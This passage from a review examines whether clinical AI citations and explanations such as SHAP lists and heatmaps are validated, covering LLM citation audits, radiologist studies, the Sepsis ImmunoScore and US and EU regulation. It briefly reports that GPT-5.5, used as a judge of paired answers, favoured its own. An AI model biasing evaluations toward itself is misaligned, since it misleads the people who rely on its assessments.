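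SourceCheckup is the best-known test of whether the sources a language model cites support its statements. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the software splits each response into individual statements and checks each one against the sources the model provided. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven models, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

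Those last two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported, rather than about half. Some responses are much worse than average, so a doctor who finds one citation sound has learned little about the next answer.

Reported failure rates depend heavily on how failure is defined. A later paper, *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), presents a system for rare diseases that draws on a structured database of evidence. In an audit of 200 of the system's claims, GPT-4.1 classified 1% of the cited abstracts as explicitly contradicting the claim. This figure is not comparable with the 30% for GPT-4o because it excludes abstracts that neither support nor contradict the claim, such as those on an unrelated subject.

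*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter rule for systems that cite a patient's own record. A claim counts as supported only if the cited entry backs it up and comes from the right patient, the right hospital visit and a consistent time. Under this rule, a statement that the patient's lactate is now 4.2 would fail if it cited yesterday's blood test, even though the test is real and the number is correct.

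### Physicians' ratings of a product that cites sources

OpenEvidence is a commercial tool that answers doctors' clinical questions with references. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In June 2026, 149 US physicians made 1,156 blinded comparisons between pairs of answers to 620 real questions. OpenEvidence did best on all five qualities they rated. Its largest lead was on source quality, where the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points.

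In that analysis, the physicians could not see the citations, so they rated how well sourced an answer seemed from its text alone. The results were similar for a second group who saw the citations, but physicians typically took about two minutes to compare two answers on all five qualities, which left little time to open the articles. Their agreement on which answer was easier to verify was only slightly better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.09). OpenEvidence also supplied the questions and ran the survey, although outside researchers analysed the results.

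*Promise or Precaution* also relies on overall ratings. Eleven clinicians in six countries graded OpenEvidence's answers on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of them as completely or almost entirely accurate. The score for argument and evidence was lower, at 75%. Neither study checked each statement against its source, so neither gives a figure comparable to Wu and colleagues' 30%.

Running that check at scale requires a language model as the judge, which also needs validation. Wu and colleagues had doctors assess the material independently, and the doctors' assessments supported the main findings. Feng and colleagues had less success when they asked language models to repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and the average correlation between its rankings and the physicians' was −0.2. Judging which of two answers is better is a less clearly defined task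 than deciding whether an article supports a sentence, so a model may do better at the second.

### Effects on radiologists' decisions

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasons lead doctors to accept wrong answers. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked unaided. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

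Participants who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this also removed cases where the reasoning might have helped most.

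The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, it counts only the first diagnosis.

| GPT-4 output | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

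Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. It helped compared with the list of five diagnoses, which did far more harm, but radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

The middle column covers cases like the 180 patients in the earlier example who had a correct prediction and a misleading explanation. With either the short answer or the list, radiologists followed correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong, but with step-by-step reasoning they followed them slightly more often. These comparisons are rough because the researchers did not assign the errors at random and the cases differed between columns. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four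 cases.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of fluency, because the three formats differed in length and content as well as style. In a direct test, two groups of doctors would read the same wrong diagnosis and the same reasons, one group in a polished paragraph and the other in bare notes.

Doctors may also gain little from a model that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review, found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians trained in how AI works and fails.

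## Explanation tools adopted without validation

Developers can quickly add SHAP or Grad-CAM to a finished predictor because free software exists for both. Testing the resulting explanations takes much longer, and most developers who publish their work report little or no testing.

### Reviews of published research

Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 62 studies that added explanations to software for clinical decisions. Sixteen measured fidelity, or how closely the explanation matched the predictor. Ten checked whether explanations stayed the same when the input changed slightly, and six compared heatmaps with regions that experts had marked. In nine, clinicians rated the explanations, and 12 discussed cases qualitatively.

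Even 16 out of 62 is probably an overestimate of how often the field validates its explanations. The reviewers scored each study on a ten-point checklist that included points for evaluating fidelity and involving clinicians or other users, and they excluded any study that scored below five. Studies that never tested their explanations were therefore more likely to be excluded. Fidelity can also mean only that two models' outputs agree, and Rudin's reoffending example shows that an explanation model can agree with a predictor for the wrong reasons.

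The review's figures conflict in places. The number of studies that measured trust is 9 in one passage and 14 in another, and one table lists 15 uses of Grad-CAM in total while another lists 22 in imaging alone. The overall pattern is still clear. About 54 of the studies (87%) reported that explanations made the predictor easier to interpret, but only 26 measured interpretability quantitatively, so at least 28 made the claim without a quantitative measure.

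Abbas and colleagues also found that clinicians' trust scores were 12 to 18 percentage points higher in studies with accurate predictors and high fidelity than in studies that never measured their explanations. This is weak evidence that better explanations raise trust, because the studies used different predictors, doctors and questionnaires, and at most 14 studies measured trust.

The results for dental imaging are worse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, most of which used Grad-CAM or a closely related method. None tested faithfulness. In 56 studies, researchers checked whether the explanation pointed to an anatomically sensible place, but mostly by eye. Only six studies used a formal measure of location, such as overlap with a marked lesion. Three studies assessed usability, and one measured clinicians'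 trust.

The finding that no study tested faithfulness depends partly on a strict definition. Two of the dental studies evaluated their explanations by ablation (removing a component and measuring the effect), and a more lenient reviewer might have counted them. About a quarter of the studies concerned forensic dentistry, where a misleading heatmap is unlikely to affect anyone's treatment.

Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of the 169 studies they reviewed in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*. None of the 16 comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. Two other studies compared a predictor with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

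According to the review's tables, eight of those 16 studies used the same public collection of 400 cases or a copy of it. Their predictors all identified existing kidney disease rather than forecasting it. Explanations in this kind of study often gave high importance to creatinine, a blood marker that doctors use to diagnose the disease. Such an explanation mostly repeats the definition of the disease, so although any kidney specialist would find it plausible, it is little evidence that the method would work on a harder problem.

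Sound is harder to explain than images, because software usually converts a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and few clinicians can tell what a bright patch on it would sound like. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of voice and speech. Most relied on reading the explanations qualitatively, and none reported having clinicians or other intended users work with them.

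A qualitative reading can make almost any pattern seem reasonable. In one study in the review, Fu and colleagues trained a network to recognise schizophrenia from recordings of 28 patients and 28 healthy people. Grad-CAM highlighted low frequencies, which suggested articulation errors that fitted the flattened emotion seen in schizophrenia. In another study, Jeong and colleagues found that a heatmap highlighted high frequencies, which fitted the muffled speech of Parkinson's disease. Both readings may be right, but it would have been hard to judge either heatmap a failure. Jeong and colleagues did at least check theirs against annotations.

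| Field | Studies with explanations | Tested faithfulness or fidelity | Involved clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support (Abbas and colleagues) | 62 | 16 | 18, in design or evaluation |
| Dental imaging (Al-Hammad and colleagues) | 61 | 0 | 28, to review explanations |
| Kidney disease (Suleiman and colleagues) | 16 of 169 | Not counted | None validated explanations comprehensively |
| Voice and speech (Ebraheem and colleagues) | 30 | Not counted | None in trials with intended users |

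Ebraheem and colleagues also cite a review by Salih and colleagues, in which 47% of cardiology studies had no formal evaluation of their explanations. All these figures describe only what was published, and some researchers may have run tests they didn't report.

Much of this research also validates its predictors poorly. Only two of the 61 dental studies tested the predictor on patients from another institution or region, and only 21 of the 169 kidney studies used any kind of external validation. Suleiman and colleagues judged none of the kidney studies to be at low risk of bias. The neglect of explanations is therefore partly due to weak research in general. But reviewers have standard instruments for grading predictor studies, while Al-Hammad and colleagues had none for grading how well a study had evaluated its explanations.

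### Imaging products on the US market

In the United States, companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that diagnoses disease. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the agency cleared 104 AI products that help doctors look for disease in medical images. About 59% were triage software, which moves suspicious scans up the queue without marking the image. Another 19% were detection software, which marks possible lesions.

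Most of these products gave no explanation of their output. Those that did usually showed a location, using a marker such as a box or heatmap. Five described the finding in words, five gave measurements such as its size, and one displayed similar past cases. None offered a counterfactual. The figures cover only software that uses deep learning on images and exclude tools that work from health records, such as sepsis predictors.

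Triage software that only flags a scan doesn't explain why it did so, but users may still take a flag to mean more than it does. The FDA has written to remind healthcare providers that triage software for blocked brain arteries cannot rule out a blockage.

Detection software marks suspected lesions on an image as its main output, and the company can test those marks against lesions that experts have outlined. Other software might give a cancer score and add a heatmap to support it, and doctors will take the bright area as the reason for the score. To check whether it is, the company also needs to alter that area and rerun the software to see whether the score changes. A survey that counts both kinds of mark as explanations cannot show how many products need this extra test.

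### The Sepsis ImmunoScore's list of reasons

In April 2024, the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the company Prenosis. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, describes it as the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis authorised by the agency. Doctors use it for adults with suspected sepsis when they order a blood culture. It gives a single result, like a laboratory test, and does not monitor the patient continuously. The FDA's decision summary, which the medical software firm Innolitics has republished, explains how the product works and how Prenosis tested it.

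The predictor is a random forest, which averages the results of 1,000 decision trees. It uses up to 22 inputs, including age, vital signs and blood tests. Twelve are compulsory, and the software can estimate the other ten if they are missing. A final step converts the average into a score from 0 to 100, and fixed thresholds assign the patient to one of four risk categories.

The software then estimates each input's SHAP value from 100 rounds of random sampling, with the average score in the training data as the base value. It starts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the same inputs always produce the same list. Nurses aren't confused by reasons that change order when they reopen a result, but the fixed seed hides the sampling error without reducing it. In the earlier lactate example, 100 random orders would leave a standard error of 0.7 points.

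The FDA's summary includes an example screen for a patient with a score of 92. The screen lists seven measurements under increased risk, including a respiratory rate of 63, a systolic blood pressure of 77 and a temperature of 39.92°C. It lists four under decreased risk, which are platelets, creatinine, an age of 56 and a white blood cell count of 11.5 with a plus sign beside it. The summary doesn't explain the plus sign, which may mean "abnormal". It can't just mean "high", because the very low blood pressure has one too.

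The white cell count of 11.5 may be an accurate entry in the list of factors "decreasing risk", although many doctors would think it was a mistake because they associate a raised count with infection. The explanation compares the patient with the average patient in the training data, where everyone had a suspected infection and about 32% had sepsis. A count of 11.5 is only slightly high, so it might be reassuring compared with that group. The patient's age may lower the score for the same reason, because the average age in the training data was 64. But the screen's heading does not mention the comparison group, so a doctor could easily conclude that a raised white cell count protects against sepsis, or that the software is broken and its score of 92 is wrong too.

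The comparison group can also differ from the patients in a particular hospital. In Bhargava and colleagues' external validation group, 22% of patients had sepsis, compared with 32% in the training data. A measurement that lowers the score relative to the training average might be worrying in a hospital where sepsis is less common.

The white cell count is even harder to interpret because the predictor also uses the counts of neutrophils and lymphocytes, which are types of white blood cell. Bhargava and colleagues calculated interventional SHAP values, a method that replaces inputs independently of one another and can therefore create a patient with more neutrophils than total white cells. The total white cell count ranked last of the 22 inputs in both the development and validation patients, but white cells may still carry information about sepsis that the other two counts already supply.

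In the validation patients, the white cell count contributed an average of less than half a point out of 100, ignoring whether the contribution was positive or negative. Procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection and the most influential input, contributed just under 4 points. When a contribution is very close to zero, sampling error can determine whether the input appears to raise or lower the risk.

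The example also lists albumin, a blood protein, as unavailable. Albumin was the eighth most influential input overall. When it is missing, the software estimates a value from the patient's other measurements and uses that. The estimate may therefore have affected the score of 92, but the screen does not show whether it raised or lowered the score.

Even an accurate measure of an input's contribution to the score is hard to translate into risk, because the score is not a probability. Among the validation patients, 41% of those with scores from about 50 to 67 had sepsis, compared with 42% of those from 67 to 87 and 70% of those above 87. An input that raised a score from 55 to 80 would look about twice as important as one that raised it from 80 to 92, although only the second would move the patient into a group with a much higher rate of sepsis. The top group had only 33 patients, so the exact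 percentages are uncertain.

### Tests of the score and of the SHAP values

Prenosis tested the score much more thoroughly than the explanation. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page describes the clinical study of 746 patients at three hospitals. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record and decided whether the patient had sepsis, without seeing the score. The score's AUROC was 0.81, above the target of 0.75. The proportion of patients with sepsis rose from 3% in the low-risk category to 13%, 37% and 70% in the three higher-risk categories. Prenosis also examined deaths, intensive care admissions, missing inputs and results for different groups of patients.

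The study was weaker as an external validation because two of its three hospitals had also supplied patients for tuning the algorithm. Only the third, which contributed about half the patients, was completely new to it. The study was still a serious test of the algorithm as a predictor, but its endpoints covered only the score and the risk category, not the SHAP values.

In a separate computer test of the SHAP values, Prenosis made 200 copies of each patient's record and added random noise to the measurements. The noise stayed within limits that reflect ordinary measurement error, such as 1°C for temperature and 25% for the platelet count. The company then calculated an intraclass correlation for each input, the share of the variation in its SHAP values that comes from differences between patients rather than from the noise. A value of 1 means the noise made no difference.

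Prenosis wanted a correlation above 0.90 for the ten most influential inputs and above 0.75 for the rest, with none below 0.50, using the lower end of each confidence interval. Every input met its target except temperature, whose correlation was between 0.50 and 0.75. The FDA's summary attributes this to the large amount of noise added to temperature. That is reasonable, since an error of 1°C can turn a normal temperature into a fever, and a faithful explanation should change in response. The result also means an inaccurate thermometer could noticeably change the reasons shown on the screen.

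The summary concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct". The test supports the claim of reproducibility but not of correctness, because it never compared the values with the predictor's behaviour. Even arbitrary values, if kept fixed for each patient, would get a correlation of 1 for every input.

An individual patient's list can change even when the correlations are high. Prenosis calculated the correlations separately for each input across all patients, so they do not show how often two inputs swapped places or one moved from the increasing list to the decreasing list. If the test used the product's fixed seed, it would also have missed some of the error from random sampling.

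Prenosis then tested the screen with 30 clinicians: 15 nurses, five physicians, five physician assistants and five nurse practitioners. At least a day after a training session, they joined a video call and answered questions about a picture of the screen. They could consult the manual. The questions covered how to read the score, when staff had taken each measurement and what the SHAP values meant. All 30 participants scored above the 90% pass mark on every question.

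The study measured whether users found the SHAP values useful for assessing the risk of sepsis. But Prenosis says the display is meant only to explain the calculation, not to indicate how much weight a clinician should give each measurement. A clinician who finds the list useful for judging a patient's risk may be using it in the way the company warns against. The study had no group that saw the score alone and did not measure whether the list improved decisions.

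The ImmunoScore's explanation has therefore been partly validated. Prenosis published evidence that the SHAP values are fairly stable under measurement error and that trained clinicians understand the display, which is more evidence than most of the studies in the reviews above contain. The FDA's summary describes no test of whether the SHAP values are faithful to the random forest or of how they affect care, although the company may have done such work without publishing it.

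### The special controls for sepsis software

The ImmunoScore was a new type of device, so the FDA wrote special controls, which are rules that also apply to later products of the same type. The FDA (2024) order requires clinical testing in a representative group of patients, results for each relevant subgroup, and separate data for training and testing. Computer tests must cover errors in the inputs, missing inputs, and whether higher scores go with higher risk. Companies must also show that the intended users can interpret the results correctly and monitor the device's performance after release.

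None of the controls mentions explanations, but some could cover them if the agency counts explanations as "outputs". Companies have to test the "reproducibility of the outputs" when the inputs change, and the decision summary for the ImmunoScore lists SHAP values among the algorithm's outputs. Under that reading, a later sepsis product with a list of reasons would need a stability test like Prenosis's. The controls don't clearly require a test of faithfulness, so a company could meet all of them with a list that is stable and readable but wrong.

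The order lists overreliance on the display and misinterpretation of it as risks to health, and addresses them through user testing, labelling and information on how to interpret the output. These measures help clinicians avoid misreading an explanation, but they don't help when the explanation itself is inaccurate.

Prenosis's published outline for monitoring the product also does not include any check on the SHAP values. The company will check at least once a year, or whenever it has 750 new orders, whether sepsis still becomes more common with each higher risk category. It will also look for changes in the incoming data and can switch the score off if it finds a problem. However, the SHAP values could become misleading while the categories continued to work, for instance if a hospital's patients gradually became less like those in the training data.

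### Sepsis predictors without FDA authorisation

Hospitals were already using sepsis-detection software before the FDA had reviewed any of it, as MedTech Dive noted in its report on the ImmunoScore's authorisation. The agency clarified in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a medical device. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model the same year. If the ImmunoScore was the first authorised AI tool for sepsis, Epic's model was in use for well over a year without authorisation.

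This matters for explanations because most of the public evidence about the ImmunoScore's SHAP values comes from the FDA's decision summary. The FDA doesn't write one for a product it hasn't reviewed, so a hospital that wants to know how the company tested that product's list of reasons has to ask the company or hope that independent researchers have studied it.

Wong, Dutta and their colleagues studied Epic's score on a far larger scale than Prenosis studied its own, but their accuracy figures do not cover any reasons a hospital displays beside the score. Dutta and colleagues also hid the scores from staff, so their study could not show how anyone responded to the display.

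Prenosis locked the ImmunoScore's algorithm before the clinical study, so one test of its explanations can apply to every hospital that uses the same version. But the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study each tuned Epic's model, so a list of reasons that was faithful at one might not be faithful at another, and each would need to test its own version.

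## What regulators and reporting standards require

Regulators in the United States and the European Union want clinicians to understand the software they use, but none of the rules described here clearly requires a company to show that its explanations are accurate. Two voluntary guidelines for researchers, FUTURE-AI and CLIX-M, do call for evidence that explanations are correct.

### The US exemption for software that shows its basis

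In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
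- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

These conditions are law. FDA interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, whose current version dates from 29 January 2026. That interpretation is not binding, and companies may meet the conditions in other ways.

For the fourth condition, the agency recommends that companies identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also give information about the individual patient, including any missing data. Clinicians should be able to see how its logic applied to that patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient met.

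One example in the guidance is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and it is not for urgent use. The agency would still regulate it as a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs or describe its data, and it gives the clinician no help in understanding "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

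A SHAP list would be an obvious way to supply those key variables. FDA recommends sharing validation results for the algorithm and its recommendations, and notes that some developers may need usability tests to check whether they meet the fourth condition. It does not recommend testing whether the variables on the screen are the ones that influenced the recommendation.

### Does the exemption reward untested explanations?

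Suppose two companies sell the same predictor of long-term heart disease risk, which uses only ordinary health records. The first company's product shows only the risk, so it fails the fourth condition and is a device. The second company's product also shows a list of reasons and the other recommended information, so it is exempt. The second company can sell its software without the agency's permission, and no agency reviewer examines the list. The company therefore has a commercial reason to display an explanation but is not obliged to test it.

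DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the guidance as expanding what software can do without oversight if, among other things, the software "explains itself well enough". It warns that the quality of explanations will vary.

The text of the guidance supports this reading, with some qualifications. The company has to disclose its inputs, data and validation results as well as a list of reasons. A false list arguably fails the fourth condition too, since it doesn't let anyone review the real basis for a recommendation. However, the condition depends on what the software is intended to do, and a company that has never tested its list may sincerely believe it is accurate.

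Only some exempt software has this problem. One of the agency's examples is software that matches patients with kidney failure to the treatment options in a practice guideline. Its recommendations are actually based on the guideline's criteria, which a doctor can check against the patient's record. The risk comes from opaque predictors that rely on a separate explanation model to supply their reasons. The guidance leaves room for these because it includes AI among the methods a company might describe as the basis for its recommendations.

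The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth in 2026, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance lists software that raises alerts for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device, so the sepsis screen would not be exempt even if its list of reasons were perfectly accurate.

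Covington notes that the agency has still not defined "time-critical", although some of its examples help clarify the term. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The incentive to add an untested explanation is therefore strongest for less urgent decisions based on health records. A wrong explanation is less likely to cause immediate harm in these cases, but clinicians have more time to read and act on it.

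### Rules for software that is a device

If software counts as a device, the company may need to give the FDA evidence about it before selling it, but there is no general requirement to include an explanation. The special controls for sepsis software also do not clearly require companies to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The draft covers transparency, bias and monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that Michelle Tarver, who leads the agency's device centre, had told a conference that developers should validate AI algorithms in the population that will use them. That requirement concerns the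 predictor's external validity, and a company could meet it without testing the explanations.

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published transparency principles for machine learning medical devices. The principles, which are not binding, treat explainability as one aspect of transparency and define it as the degree to which the software's logic can be explained in a way people understand. This definition does not address whether the explanation is true.

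Rules for products based on language models are even less settled. In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper proposes judging risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It also states that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if another company built the underlying model. A written rationale could reasonably count as part of the device, but Covington's summary mentions no separate test for rationales. Formal policy could take months or years.

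### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its main requirements apply to systems it classifies as high risk. AI in a medical device is high risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, such as emergency patient triage. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) describes all AI tools in healthcare as high risk, which is broader than the Act's definition.

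Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, companies must make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output, where applicable. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using any interpretation tools available. They must also be aware of automation bias and able to override the system. Neither article requires a post hoc explanation or a test of its faithfulness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not specify whether this applies to explanations shown on the screen, though a regulator could decide that it does.

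Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, so a patient might be able to invoke it after an emergency triage decision, but it does not cover medical devices in general. The hospital has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That is different from explaining how the predictor calculated its score, so a SHAP list would probably not be enough.

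The EU AI Act's rules were originally due to apply to the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company therefore needs to check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose. Manufacturers must also support their clinical claims with evidence. The regulation has no specific rule on AI explanations, but a company that claimed its heatmaps helped radiologists find more tumours would be making a clinical claim, and evidence about the predictor alone would not support it.

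| Instrument | Asks for an explanation? | Asks for evidence that it is accurate? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US decision support exemption | Yes, clinicians must be able to review the basis | No explicit test | The law is, the guidance is not |
| US draft guidance on AI devices | Covers transparency | Final text not yet published | No |
| US, UK and Canadian transparency principles | Encourages understandable logic | No explicit test | No |
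| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Requires output that users can interpret | No explicit test | Yes, once they apply |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for some decisions | No explicit test | Yes, once it applies |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Only through general rules on performance and claims | Yes |

### TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and FUTURE-AI

Reporting standards list what researchers should include when they publish a study. A journal can make them a condition of publication, but they are not law. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies of an AI system in live care.

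Researchers following DECIDE-AI should describe the system's outputs, how they were presented to users, and how often users agreed with them. Their reports could therefore help show how clinicians responded to an explanation, but not necessarily whether the explanation was faithful. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) argue that TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists do not adequately address how to evaluate explanations or how clinicians should use them.

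FUTURE-AI is a guideline for developing and using healthcare AI, not just for reporting studies of it. A group that grew to 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on its 30 recommendations over two years and eight rounds of feedback. One of the two recommendations about explanations is to decide with users whether the tool needs an explanation at all and, if so, what for. For example, a tool that outlines organs on a scan may not need one.

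The second is to test the explanation, first by computer for correctness and then with users for its effects on their satisfaction, confidence and clinical performance. Developers should also check for problems such as sensitivity to noise or unreasonable increases in users' confidence. This resembles the argument for validating explanations separately, since it requires evidence that they are both accurate and useful.

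But the experts gave this second recommendation a low priority. They rated each recommendation as either "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for research prototypes and for tools ready for patients. In both cases, testing the predictor on external data is highly recommended, while testing the explanation is only recommended. Only four of the 30 recommendations, including this one, have the lower rating for tools ready for patients. Lekadir and colleagues do not explain the rating. The reason may be that some tools have no explanation to test, but the experts could have applied a higher rating only to tools that have one.

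### The CLIX-M checklist

CLIX-M covers only explanations. Its 14 items fall into four categories: purpose, clinical attributes, decision attributes and model attributes. The table shows what Brankovic and colleagues suggest for each item.

| Category | Item | Suggested measure or action |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1. Purpose | State what the explanation is for |
| Clinical | 2. Domain relevance | Four-point rating, or hit rate for images |
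| Clinical | 3. Reasonableness | Four-point rating of agreement with clinical reasoning |
| Clinical | 4. Actionability | Four-point rating of usefulness for decisions |
| Decision | 5. Correctness | Share of explanations that match a ground truth, or IoU and hit rate for images |
| Decision | 6. Confidence | Confidence intervals from resampled data or retrained models |
| Decision | 7. Consistency | Agreement between methods on the top inputs, their order and their signs |
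| Decision | 8. Robustness | If several methods are combined, which ones and how |
| Decision | 9. Causal validity | Comparison with known causes, where possible |
| Model | 10. Narrative reasoning | Links between explanations and the course of patients' illness |
| Model | 11. Bias and fairness | Influence of inputs such as age and race, alongside fairness metrics |
| Model | 12. Troubleshooting | Main inputs in correct predictions compared with those in wrong ones |
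| Model | 13. Interpretation | Discussion of the findings and earlier research |
| Model | 14. Limitations | Discussion of what the explanation cannot show |

The paper is not entirely consistent about this structure. It also calls the third item "coherence". Its table lists narrative reasoning under model attributes, but its text discusses it under decision attributes.

For the clinical items, several experts rate each explanation, for example from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings into one score, because an explanation can be relevant without being actionable. For example, a long hospital stay may be a sign of risk, but a doctor cannot shorten the time the patient has already spent there.

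Researchers can measure confidence by repeatedly sampling part of the data, such as 70%, and recalculating each input's overall importance. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Retraining the predictor with different random starting points takes longer but also captures instability in the model. Both approaches describe the importance of inputs across many patients, so a nurse cannot use them to judge how certain the list of important inputs is for one patient.

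Under the correctness item, which comes closest to treating an explanation like a prediction, researchers should compare explanations with a ground truth and report the share that are correct. Choosing that ground truth is difficult. For images, the suggested measures are intersection over union (IoU) and hit rate, which test plausibility rather than faithfulness. Hit rate is also listed under domain relevance, so researchers could use a single number as evidence of two supposedly different qualities.

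None of the checklist's 14 items explicitly requires researchers to change the predictor or its inputs and check whether the explanation fits the result. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist without testing faithfulness. They could also complete it without comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the explanation, because the actionability item relies on ratings. The checklist has no general pass marks. In one of its examples, explanations match the ground truth only 40% of the time, but an expert considers the main inputs clinically relevant, and the researchers simply report both findings.

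Brankovic and colleagues recommend that dashboards show clinicians only highly relevant, actionable inputs and offer others, such as length of stay, at most as optional context. Following this advice could make explanations less faithful. If length of stay had the largest effect on a patient's score, a list without it would be easier to act on but would misrepresent the reason for the score. A display could avoid this by stating how much of the score came from inputs not shown.

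The checklist draws on a qualitative study by the Australian e-Health Research Centre on ethical risks in clinical AI tools, and on recent papers its developers found through PubMed. They call it provisional. In the 2025 paper, they planned to register it with the EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, and to seek wider agreement through a Delphi process, in which experts comment and vote over several rounds. They illustrated the checklist with hypothetical AI applications and reported no study that had used it. They expected it to be validated in trials at several institutions as more people adopted it.

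## A validation procedure for an explanation model

A company can find suitable tests for validating an explanation in published research, but it has to choose among them, put them in order and decide what counts as a pass. This section shows how the tests fit together using a hypothetical sepsis predictor, with illustrative results and thresholds. The predictor uses 20 measurements from a patient's record to give a score from 0 to 100. Beside the score, the screen lists the five measurements with the largest SHAP values, each with an arrow showing whether it raised or lowered the score.

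### State the claim

The company first writes down who will use the list and for what decision. Here, an emergency doctor who has just received an alert uses it to judge whether the alert is false. Stan and colleagues treat accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness, users' understanding and patient benefit as separate properties, so evidence for one cannot stand in for another. The company therefore makes two claims, either of which could turn out to be wrong:

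- Faithfulness: replacing a listed measurement with typical patients' values would move the score in the opposite direction to its arrow, and no unlisted measurement would make a clearly bigger difference.
- Usefulness: doctors who see the list overrule more false alarms and still follow the correct ones.

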